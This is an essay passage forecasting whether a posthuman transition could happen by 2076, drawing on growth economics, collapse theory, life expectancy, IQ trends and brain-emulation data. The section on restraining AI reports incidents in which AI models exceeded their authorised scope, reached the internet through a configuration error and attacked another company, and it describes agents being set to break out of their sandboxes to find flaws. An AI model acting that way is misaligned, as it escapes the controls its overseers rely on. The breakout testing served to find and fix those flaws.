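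Shortages like these would matter greatly to a forecast for 2030 but much less to one for 2076, because fifty years is long enough to build many power stations and factories. The lasting constraint is that spending, electricity and factory output cannot keep growing several times faster than the economy that pays for them. Once they take up as large a share of the economy as people will accept, they can grow only as fast as it does. Some writers expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would loosen this constraint.

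### Whether every route has to be blocked

Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau is also a reply to arguments of this kind. Technical difficulty would stop progress for good only if it blocked every route to a posthuman condition. Each route would have to require an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or from parts they have tested separately.

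Bostrom considers some arguments that such barriers exist. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices can make complex systems more dangerous by adding complexity, and Lanier argued that software has run into a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, and thinks barriers are unlikely to block all the routes in any case.

This is a persuasive argument that a posthuman transition will happen eventually. None of the causes of slowing described above would permanently prevent one. The end of CMOS would not stop biologists from slowing ageing, and expensive research still produces results. Even the calculation with a constant number of researchers gave a 2,000-fold improvement by 2076, with further improvement after that.

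A forecast of a posthuman transition by 2076 can fail even if no route to it is blocked. Suppose three routes would take 30, 40 and 60 years at the recent pace of progress. If progress on all three slowed to half that pace, they would take 60, 80 and 120 years, too long for any of them to meet the forecast.

Having several routes improves the odds of meeting the deadline, but how much depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. If each of the three has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding by 2076 and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49 per cent. If they succeed or fail together, it stays at 20 per cent. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between, because the routes share some obstacles but not others. Leaking transistors are a problem only for computing, but falling research productivity affects chips, crops and medicine, and anti-ageing research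 and AI both increasingly depend on cheap computation.

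## How technological growth could be halted or reversed

A problem that affected every route to a posthuman condition at once would be harder to work around than the end of one kind of chip. Societies could collapse, the world could run short of researchers, people could give up technologies they know how to build, or governments and companies could deliberately hold research back. How much any of these matters depends on when the transition would otherwise have come. A seven-year delay would be enough to make a forecast of a transition by 2076 wrong if the transition was due in 2070, but the delay would have to last 37 years if it was due in 2040.

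### Social collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter set out the best-known general theory of collapse in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, which leaves a society with fewer officials and specialists, less trade and smaller political units. He argues that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as irrigation works, bureaucracies and armies, all of which require food, energy and labour. They first adopt the solutions that achieve the most with the fewest resources, so each further addition brings a smaller return. Eventually the additions bring almost nothing, and the society has no reserves left for the next drought or invasion.

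Rome is his main example. Conquest was very profitable at first. In 167 BC Rome seized the treasury of Macedonia and stopped levying direct taxes on its citizens in Italy. Once it had no rich neighbours left to conquer, it had to pay for garrisons out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered the shortfall by debasing the coinage, and by the late 260s AD the empire's silver coins contained less than 5 per cent silver.

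Falling research productivity fits this pattern, and Tainter himself cites declining returns in modern science and medicine. But research with declining returns can still be worth funding. Chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace of improvement, and they paid for them because better chips were worth it. The theory also gives no date, since nobody has a unit for measuring how complex a society is or how close it is to the point where complexity stops being worthwhile.

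Bostrom points out that every past collapse was local, and other advanced societies carried on from where the failed one had stopped. Tainter thinks this protection has gone. In a world full of states, neighbours prop up or absorb any country that fails, so he expects the next collapse, if one comes, to be global. Bostrom accepts that nuclear war or growing interdependence could make civilisation vulnerable as a whole, but he finds it hard to think of a collapse that humanity would survive and never recover from. Even if Bostrom is right about the long run, a collapse that took a century to recover from would still delay a posthuman transition past 2076.

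Smaller catastrophes might not halt technological growth for long. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of the end of the Second World War, with help from countries that had escaped the worst damage. Climate change may also delay growth by years rather than centuries. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per person. In an economy growing by 2 per cent a year, a 20 per cent loss equals about eleven years of growth.

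Estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe vary widely. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. If the risk is the same every year, that implies about a 30 per cent chance of collapse in the next fifty years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 20 per cent. Bostrom warns that scholars who consider the threats severe are more likely to write books about them, which is a reason to give more weight to the tournament than to Rees's estimate. Even so, a risk of several per cent by 2076 is too large to leave out of a forecast.

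*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model, World3, to predict a global downturn. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3 for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. The model links population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. As industry uses up the richest deposits, it has to spend more of its capital on extracting what remains, leaving less to replace worn-out factories. Once factories wear out faster than they are replaced, output falls. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls too, and then population.

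Bostrom says that *The Limits to Growth* and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* both predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. That description fits Ehrlich's book better. In the standard run of World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth*, the downturn comes in the first half of the 21st century, so that prediction has not clearly failed yet.

Two recent studies compared World3 with newer data. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that the world had followed two of the model's scenarios most closely. In one, which assumes twice the original resources, pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, which assumes very rapid technological progress, growth levels off without a collapse. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to match the data better, and it still produced overshoot and collapse, with somewhat later and higher peaks.

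The close fit is weak evidence of a coming collapse because World3's scenarios look much alike until their turning points, just as S-curves with different ceilings look alike early on. Herrington's two best-matching scenarios go in opposite directions after that. Economists have objected since the 1970s that the model leaves out prices, which rise when a material becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it, recycle it or find a substitute. If World3 is right despite this objection, industrial output would start falling decades before 2076, leaving research on every route short of money.

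### A shrinking supply of researchers

Growth could also end without any disaster if there were too few people to have new ideas. Most theories of growth assume a constant or growing population. Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population* (2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks indefinitely.

In the simplest version of his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, who are a fixed share of the population. If knowledge now grows at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate η (eta), then after t years knowledge is growing at

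ge^(−ηt)

If the population shrinks at a constant rate, each year adds less to knowledge than the one before, and total future growth is finite. Knowledge approaches a ceiling of e^(g/η) times its present level, where g is the current growth rate of knowledge and η is the rate of population decline. If both rates are 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times the present level. If ideas also get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, the ceiling is only about 1.6 times. Living standards stagnate while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

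Over fifty years the effect is much milder. At the same rates, and assuming that new ideas do not become harder to find, knowledge would be 48 per cent above today's level in 2076, compared with 65 per cent if the population had stayed constant. The difference is about eleven years of progress.

World population is also unlikely to start declining within fifty years. The United Nations projected in 2024 that it would grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Birth rates could fall faster than projected, as they have in several countries, but most people who will be doing research in 2050 are already alive. But China's population is already shrinking, and the UN expects it to more than halve by 2100.

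Whether the number of researchers can keep rising matters more before 2076. At the doubling every 13 years that Bloom and colleagues found necessary, research effort would have to grow roughly 14-fold in fifty years. The world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018, by UNESCO's count, so it would need nearly 130 million, or about one person in 80. South Korea, one of the most research-intensive countries, has about one in 110. The whole world could conceivably exceed South Korea's current share by 2076, but this would take an enormous expansion of education in India and Africa. A shortage of researchers is therefore more likely to slow the transition than to halt it, and it would matter much less if machines could do the research.

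### Technologies that people gave up

Individual technologies have gone backwards even while the world economy grew. Between 1977 and 2003, Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried passengers from London to New York in about three and a half hours. After it was retired, the trip again took seven or eight. Engineers still knew how to build such an aircraft, but few people would pay its high fares to save four hours. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land, and only two airlines ever bought it. After a fatal crash in 2000 and the slump in air travel that followed the attacks of September 2001, those airlines could no longer fill enough seats to pay for its upkeep.

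Crewed flights to the Moon had a single customer, the United States government, which wanted to get there before the Soviet Union. NASA received more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966 but has received about 1 per cent or less since the mid-1970s. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Some knowledge was also lost. NASA kept the drawings of the Saturn V rocket, but the suppliers closed and the workers retired. When young NASA engineers took apart one of its surviving engines in the early 2010s, they found that the original builders had made many adjustments by hand and never written them down. Engineers could relearn all this, but it would take years.

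Stagnation of this kind can last a long time and still end. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, complained that lifting a kilogram into orbit still cost between $5,000 and $10,000, as it had since about 1980. SpaceX has since brought the list price down to about $3,000 by landing and reusing its rockets. But the stall had lasted more than a quarter of a century, over half the time left before 2076.

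Nuclear reactors in France became more expensive to build, despite almost ideal conditions for learning by doing. Between the early 1970s and 1999, France built 58 reactors of one basic type, with a single state-owned utility, standardised designs and stable regulation. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that the construction cost per unit of capacity roughly tripled, after inflation. Official figures published two years later suggest a smaller but still substantial rise. Under Wright's law, costs should have fallen as more reactors were built. Grubler calls the increase "negative learning" and blames it partly on the size and complexity of the plants. France then built almost nothing for years, and its next reactor, at Flamanville, joined the grid in 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

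Treatments that alter the human body could face the same problems. Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, helped people with a rare inability to process fat. It cost about a million euros, only one paying patient received it, and the manufacturer let its licence lapse in 2017. Because the disease is so rare, this is weak evidence about demand for a drug against ageing, which almost everyone might want. The greater worry for such a drug is cost. If the treatment grew more complicated as doctors gained experience with it, as French reactors did with their builders, instead of getting cheaper like transistors, a few rich people might live very long lives in 2076 while average life expectancy barely moved.

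It is much harder to imagine people entirely abandoning a technology as useful as computing. Airlines could replace Concorde with slower aircraft that most passengers found good enough, but a company that gave up computers would soon lose its customers.

### Deliberate restraint

Bostrom argues that humanity could give up technological development permanently only if enough people became unwilling to continue and their decision held everywhere, without mind control or anything like it. Delaying a posthuman transition past 2076 would also require some unwillingness to continue and wide agreement, but only for a few decades.

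Restraint in biology has already lasted for decades. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, but there has been no credible report of a cloned human. No binding world treaty forbids human cloning, but national bans, professional disapproval and the lack of any strong reason to clone a person have been enough for thirty years.

Heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit, is similarly restricted. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found policies on it in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway in 2018, and a court sent him to prison for three years. His case shows that bans can fail, but also that one breach need not lead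 to many more. Pressure on the bans is growing, however, and by 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

Even a short ban on this route would delay it past the deadline, because children take so long to grow up. If every country allowed the practice in 2050, the oldest people born under the new rules would be in their mid-twenties in 2076. They would still be a minority of the world's population, even if every parent had used it.

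AI companies have far stronger commercial reasons to carry on, but in 2026 they held back some of their work several times. Axios reported a pause at OpenAI in August. Anthropic described its own summer pause in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

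| Company | Work held back in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training of models intended for release (August) | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments (summer) | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model (from November) | At least six weeks |

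OpenAI paused AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

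Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He linked his proposal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. He wanted to place outside evaluators inside each company, have democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories responded by endorsing slower development within nine hours.

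Amodei wrote that pacing AI development does not mean halting it, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A delay of a year or two would matter to a forecast for 2030, but it could push a transition past 2076 only if the transition was already due at the very end of the fifty-year period.

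The companies' actions that autumn fit this modest aim. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, so shelving version 6.1 did not hold up its successor for long. Anthropic also released new frontier models that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The six-week delay to its next model, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was voluntary and did not follow any security incident. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

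Repeated delays would have a larger effect than single ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that Amodei suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models took six months and the law added three, with no other work possible during the wait, development would take 50% longer, and a transition due in 2060 would arrive in 2077. In practice, researchers would do plenty of useful work while they waited, so the delay would be shorter.

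Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Though only a bill, it shows how far unwillingness had spread by the end of 2026. OpenAI's leaders had also shifted toward restraint. Lotz describes an essay in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence.

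China is the main obstacle to a long delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would be less likely to overtake them than many people assume, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, for a while. But a 14-month lead cannot sustain a 30-year pause, which would need China's agreement or a Chinese government that had come to fear the technology for its own reasons.

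To enforce such an agreement for a few decades, governments could monitor computing hardware, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and a data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. Governments would also need something to measure, and thezvi reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. But monitoring hardware would become less effective over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. After twenty years of such improvements, a dangerous system might fit in a building that no inspector would notice. Research on algorithms would therefore have to slow as well, and that is much harder to police.

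AI could therefore be restrained for a few decades without anything close to Bostrom's conditions, but nothing that governments or companies had agreed to by the end of November 2026 would achieve this. A frightening accident could change that quickly. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July did little lasting damage, but within two months it had helped persuade rival chief executives to call for slower AI development.

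### Vinge's futures without a singularity

In a February 2007 talk, Vinge described what the future might look like without a singularity, though he still considered a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In this scenario, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", programmers never learn to make good use of more powerful hardware, and large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can rescue them. Customers stop asking for faster computers they can't use, manufacturers put off improvements, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research also stagnates because it depends on better computers, and by 2040 the singularity has still not happened.

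Vinge's chain of causes begins with weak demand, as Concorde's decline did. So far the opposite has happened. AI systems now write much of their developers' software, and the companies that run them are buying chips faster than factories can make them. The later steps in the chain could still happen if AI stopped earning enough to pay for its hardware, but software has not failed in the way Vinge imagined.

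He then described three ways in which history might continue. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation, and one "bad afternoon" of war eventually leads to extinction. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully to about three billion and education spreads prosperity everywhere. "The Wheel of Time" is a long series of disasters and recoveries, in which archaeologists and people who salvage old software become the most useful members of society. Vinge thought this last scenario the most probable. It closely resembles the recurrent collapse that Bostrom finds hard to defend. But the objection that such a cycle must eventually break does not apply to the period before 2076, because a single collapse would be enough to prevent a posthuman transition by then.

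The Golden Age is the most relevant of the three to the definition of a posthuman transition. Vinge recommends research on extending youthful life, because people who expect to be around in 500 years will take better care of the future. If most people could expect to live that long, their society would pass Bostrom's threshold for life expectancy and so reach a posthuman condition without a singularity or superhuman machines.

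## Whether better tools change human beings

The third premise of the exponential argument is that enough technological improvement produces capacities beyond the human range. Its defenders usually support it with curves for computers or DNA sequencers, which measure tools. Governments have recorded deaths for nearly two centuries, so we can also check how much longer people have lived as their tools improved. Researchers have measured intelligence directly too, and have tracked progress towards emulating brains. Extending these trends gives some idea of when each would reach the posthuman range.

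### Lifespan

The longest of these trends is the rise in life expectancy. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 160 years. For women, it went from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to about 85 in Japan in 2000. Experts proposed upper limits throughout the 20th century, and according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*, populations exceeded them within five years on average. In 1928, Louis Dublin put the maximum life expectancy below 65, a figure that New Zealand had already passed.

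But the trend in life expectancy is a straight line, even though computing and the world economy were growing exponentially for much of that time. Japanese women can now expect to live about 87 years. If that figure rose by a quarter of a year annually, it would reach about 100 in 2076 and would take about 1,650 years to reach Bostrom's threshold of 500. Even if the rise from 45 to 85 in 160 years is treated as exponential growth, the rate is only about 0.4 per cent a year, and getting from 87 to 500 would take some 440 years.

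Life expectancy has risen in a straight line because an adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If medicine halves the risk at every age, an 80-year-old faces the risk that a 72-year-old used to face, and adults gain about eight years. The next halving adds only another eight. Death rates that fall by 2 per cent a year halve every 35 years, which adds 0.23 years of life per year, close to what Oeppen and Vaupel found. So an exponential fall in death rates produces a linear rise in lifespan, and the 52 or so halvings needed to reach 500 would take about 1,800 years. To get there sooner, researchers would have to slow ageing itself, so that the risk climbs less steeply with age.

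Record life expectancy has also fallen behind the trend line since 2000. At a quarter of a year per year, life expectancy for Japanese women would have risen from 84.6 to more than 89 by 2019, but it reached only 87.4 (women in Hong Kong reached about 88). In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky recalls predicting in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85, or 88 for women and 82 for men.

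In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will survive to 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing. Even those shares would be a large advance, since *Swedish centenarian health* puts the chance of reaching 100 in Sweden in 2022 at 2 per cent for women and 0.5 per cent for men. Olshansky and colleagues define "radical" life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, but at that pace life expectancy would take nearly 1,400 years to reach 500.

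These figures all use period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of a single year. Cohort life expectancy follows people born in the same year through their lives, so it includes the medical progress they live to see. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) calculated it for 23 rich countries. In the leading countries it rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would have a life expectancy of 100. Six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort for people born between 1939 and 2000, and none of those cohorts was forecast to reach a life expectancy of 100.

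Some forecasting methods have been too pessimistic in the past, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the six on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Several underestimated the gains. For the leading countries, the average error ranged from 13 to 79 per cent of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, so this bias could explain much of the forecast slowdown under one method but very little under another.

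The better evidence comes from deaths that have already happened. In Switzerland, smaller gains among children under five explain 54 per cent of the slowdown, and smaller gains among everyone under 20 explain 70 per cent. Few children in rich countries now die, so doctors can save few more. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the forecast pace of mortality decline at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier pace. Even if life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per cohort, it would not reach 500 until the cohort born around 2850.

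Demographers still disagree about how much life expectancy will rise in the next few decades. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a 2026 paper, notes that it is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. The paper adds that many experts saw little left to gain in the 1960s, just before better prevention and treatment of heart disease brought large improvements. Similar success against cancer and dementia could restore the old trend, but that would bring life expectancy only to about 100 by 2076.

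### Trials on ageing

William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, makes a fair objection to all of these projections in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). He notes that nobody deployed treatments meant to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years can't show whether such treatments would work. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, likewise argues that doctors have treated diseases one at a time, whereas drugs such as rapamycin have lengthened maximum lifespan in animals.

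Experiments have extended the lives of animals. In one published in 2009, rapamycin raised the maximum lifespan of mice by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females, even though treatment began at an age comparable to 60 in humans. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. But a 14 per cent gain would raise Japanese women's life expectancy from 87 to 99, about as much as fifty more years of the old trend would, and even a doubling would raise it only to 174.

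Human trials have shown much less. In the CALERIE trial, about 145 healthy adults were asked to eat 25 per cent less for two years and managed about 12 per cent, while about 75 others ate as usual. The dieters' pace of ageing slowed by 2 to 3 per cent on one measure, but two other measures of biological age didn't change. In a Swiss trial of 777 older people, three years of omega-3 supplements lowered biological age by about three to four months on some measures. In the PEARL trial, 114 people completed 48 weeks on low-dose rapamycin or a placebo. The drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue.

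None of these trials was long enough to show whether anyone lives longer. The measures of biological age come mostly from chemical marks on DNA, and nobody has yet shown that a treatment that improves these measures also delays death. Researchers designed the TAME trial to test whether the diabetes drug metformin delays several diseases of ageing in 3,000 people, but about ten years after proposing it they were still looking for funding.

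The boldest approach is partial reprogramming, which tries to return adult cells to a younger state. In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial, in people with damaged optic nerves. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that anyone can inhibit ageing throughout the body without serious side effects. A successful eye trial would be exciting, but a life expectancy of 500 requires an annual risk of death averaging about 1 in 500, even in extreme old age. In rich countries a 90-year-old's risk is around one in seven, so treatments would have to cut it about seventyfold.

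### Intelligence

Intelligence tests give a rough idea of how far away Bostrom's cognitive threshold is. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they follow a normal curve, the highest score among eight billion people is about 195, and the threshold, two standard deviations higher, is about 225. No test works at that level, but the calculation suggests that a large fraction of humanity would have to score about 125 points above today's average.

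Average IQ scores rose during the 20th century. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a gain of about 2.8 points per decade. At that rate, a gain of 125 points would take about 450 years. Scores have since stopped rising in several rich countries, and in Norway they have fallen among men born after 1975. Psychologists also doubt that the earlier gains were entirely in general intelligence, since people improved much more on some kinds of question than on others.

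Choosing among embryos is the most developed proposal for doing better. Companies can already estimate from an embryo's DNA how it might score compared with its siblings. If a couple's embryos differ in predicted IQ with a standard deviation of s, then choosing the best of n gives an average gain of

gain = i(n) × s

where i(n) is the expected position of the best of n random draws, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so extra embryos soon add little. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed very good genetic prediction and set s at 7.5 points. They obtained gains of 11.5 points from ten embryos and 24.3 from a thousand.

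Real predictions are weaker. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. They also checked predictions of height in 28 large families, and the child predicted to be tallest was actually the tallest in only a quarter of them. In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising customers more than six points from ten embryos. Even if that claim is right, gaining 125 points at six per generation would take about 21 generations, or some 600 years.

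Repeated selection in the laboratory could be far quicker. Scientists would turn stem cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and choose again without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten, ten times over, would add just under 130 IQ points, which in theory is about enough to reach the threshold for posthuman intelligence. But nobody has yet made working human eggs from stem cells, and the genetic predictions are based on people within the ordinary range of intelligence, so they may be badly wrong about a combination of genes that no one has ever had.

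Gene editing is hard to apply to traits that many genes influence. Okbay and colleagues (2022) examined the DNA of three million people and found 3,952 variants associated with time spent in education, most of them linked to a difference of only a week or two of schooling. To increase that time substantially, an editor would have to change hundreds of variants in one embryo, after working out which ones cause the difference. The company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits, and surgeons have transplanted their kidneys into people. In human patients, doctors still mostly change one gene at a time to treat a disease. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, won its first approval in November 2023, and by September 2025 its maker had counted 39 patients treated since the launch.

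### Brain implants

Implants can also change what a brain does, but so far they have mainly repaired it. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* traces the field from cochlear implants, which grew out of work in the 1970s, through visual prostheses for blind people to robot arms that patients control by thought. More than a million people have received cochlear implants. Electronics have improved enormously in the four decades since the implants came on the market, but the implants still give poorer hearing than a healthy ear.

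Implants that read a person's intentions from brain activity are much rarer. A review by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had received one in trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had enrolled 21 people by January 2026. Its device has 1,024 electrodes and lets people with paralysis move a cursor, type and play games. In 2024 researchers in California described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. He communicated at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

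These devices have transformed their users' lives, but none has taken anyone beyond what a healthy person can do, so there is no trend in superhuman performance to extrapolate. The nearest thing to enhancement is an experimental memory implant, which in 2018 improved recall by roughly a third in a handful of people with epilepsy, many of whom already had poor memories.

The number of users could grow quickly enough. If about 150 people have implants of this kind today and the number doubles every two years, five billion people will have them by 2076. The harder problem is finding an implant that a healthy person would have brain surgery to get. In a forum discussion of enhancement, Sumner Norman expects devices for humans to have hundreds or thousands of electrodes in the next few years, or tens of thousands at best. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

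### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works for the same reasons as the original. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one missing from the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

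Researchers need to know what the neurons in a living brain do and how they connect. Their ability to record what neurons do has followed a trend that resembles Moore's law. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, reports that their exact estimate was 7.4 years, based on 56 studies, and that they predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. That forecast has come true, and recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

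Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had revised it to six years. xcorr allowed the rate of progress to increase over time and got 3.6 years for electrodes and a little under two for imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope. When Stevenson redid the analysis, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years for electrodes, depending on his assumptions.

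To extend these trends, let T be the doubling time. The number of years needed is then

t = T × log₂(neurons in the brain / neurons recorded now)

Suppose that electrodes can record 5,000 neurons today. A human brain has about 17 million times as many, which is 24 doublings, and at 7.4 years each they take 178 years. Imaging starts from about a million neurons, the record for a mouse. Other combinations give these dates:

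| Method and doubling time | Every neuron in a mouse (70 million) | Every neuron in a human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 7.4 years | 2128 | 2204 |
| Electrodes, 6 years | 2109 | 2170 |
| Electrodes, 3.6 years | 2076 | 2113 |
| Imaging, 2 years | 2038 | 2059 |

The projected dates for the human brain are almost 150 years apart, and only the one for imaging falls within fifty years. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, found a similar spread for the mouse, from two decades to more than a century.

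The imaging trend also faces the clearest physical obstacle. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Even in larval zebrafish, which are small and transparent, researchers have recorded only about 80 per cent of the neurons at once, and too slowly to catch individual signals. Urai and colleagues put the mouse record at one million neurons in 2021. Zanichelli and colleagues gave about the same figure in 2025, although doubling every two years would have raised it to four million. They consider recording every neuron in a mouse infeasible with any technology now in sight.

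They propose instead to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then work from structure alone in mammals. Anatomists can map a brain's connections, its connectome, by slicing and scanning it after death, with no time limit. They completed the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986, and the first of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000, in 2024. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that pace they would finish a mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human brain shortly after 2100, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. The largest human sample so far is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and experts have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

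Costs are falling too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost $16,500 for the worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their work, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At the average rate of decline since 1986, the cost would not fall that far until about 2060. The faster fall is plausible because most of the expense is human labour that AI can increasingly replace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing.

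Automation can't remove the physical work of slicing and imaging. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years, or 20 microscopes running for four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. That project would be huge but not impossible, and faster microscopes would shrink it.

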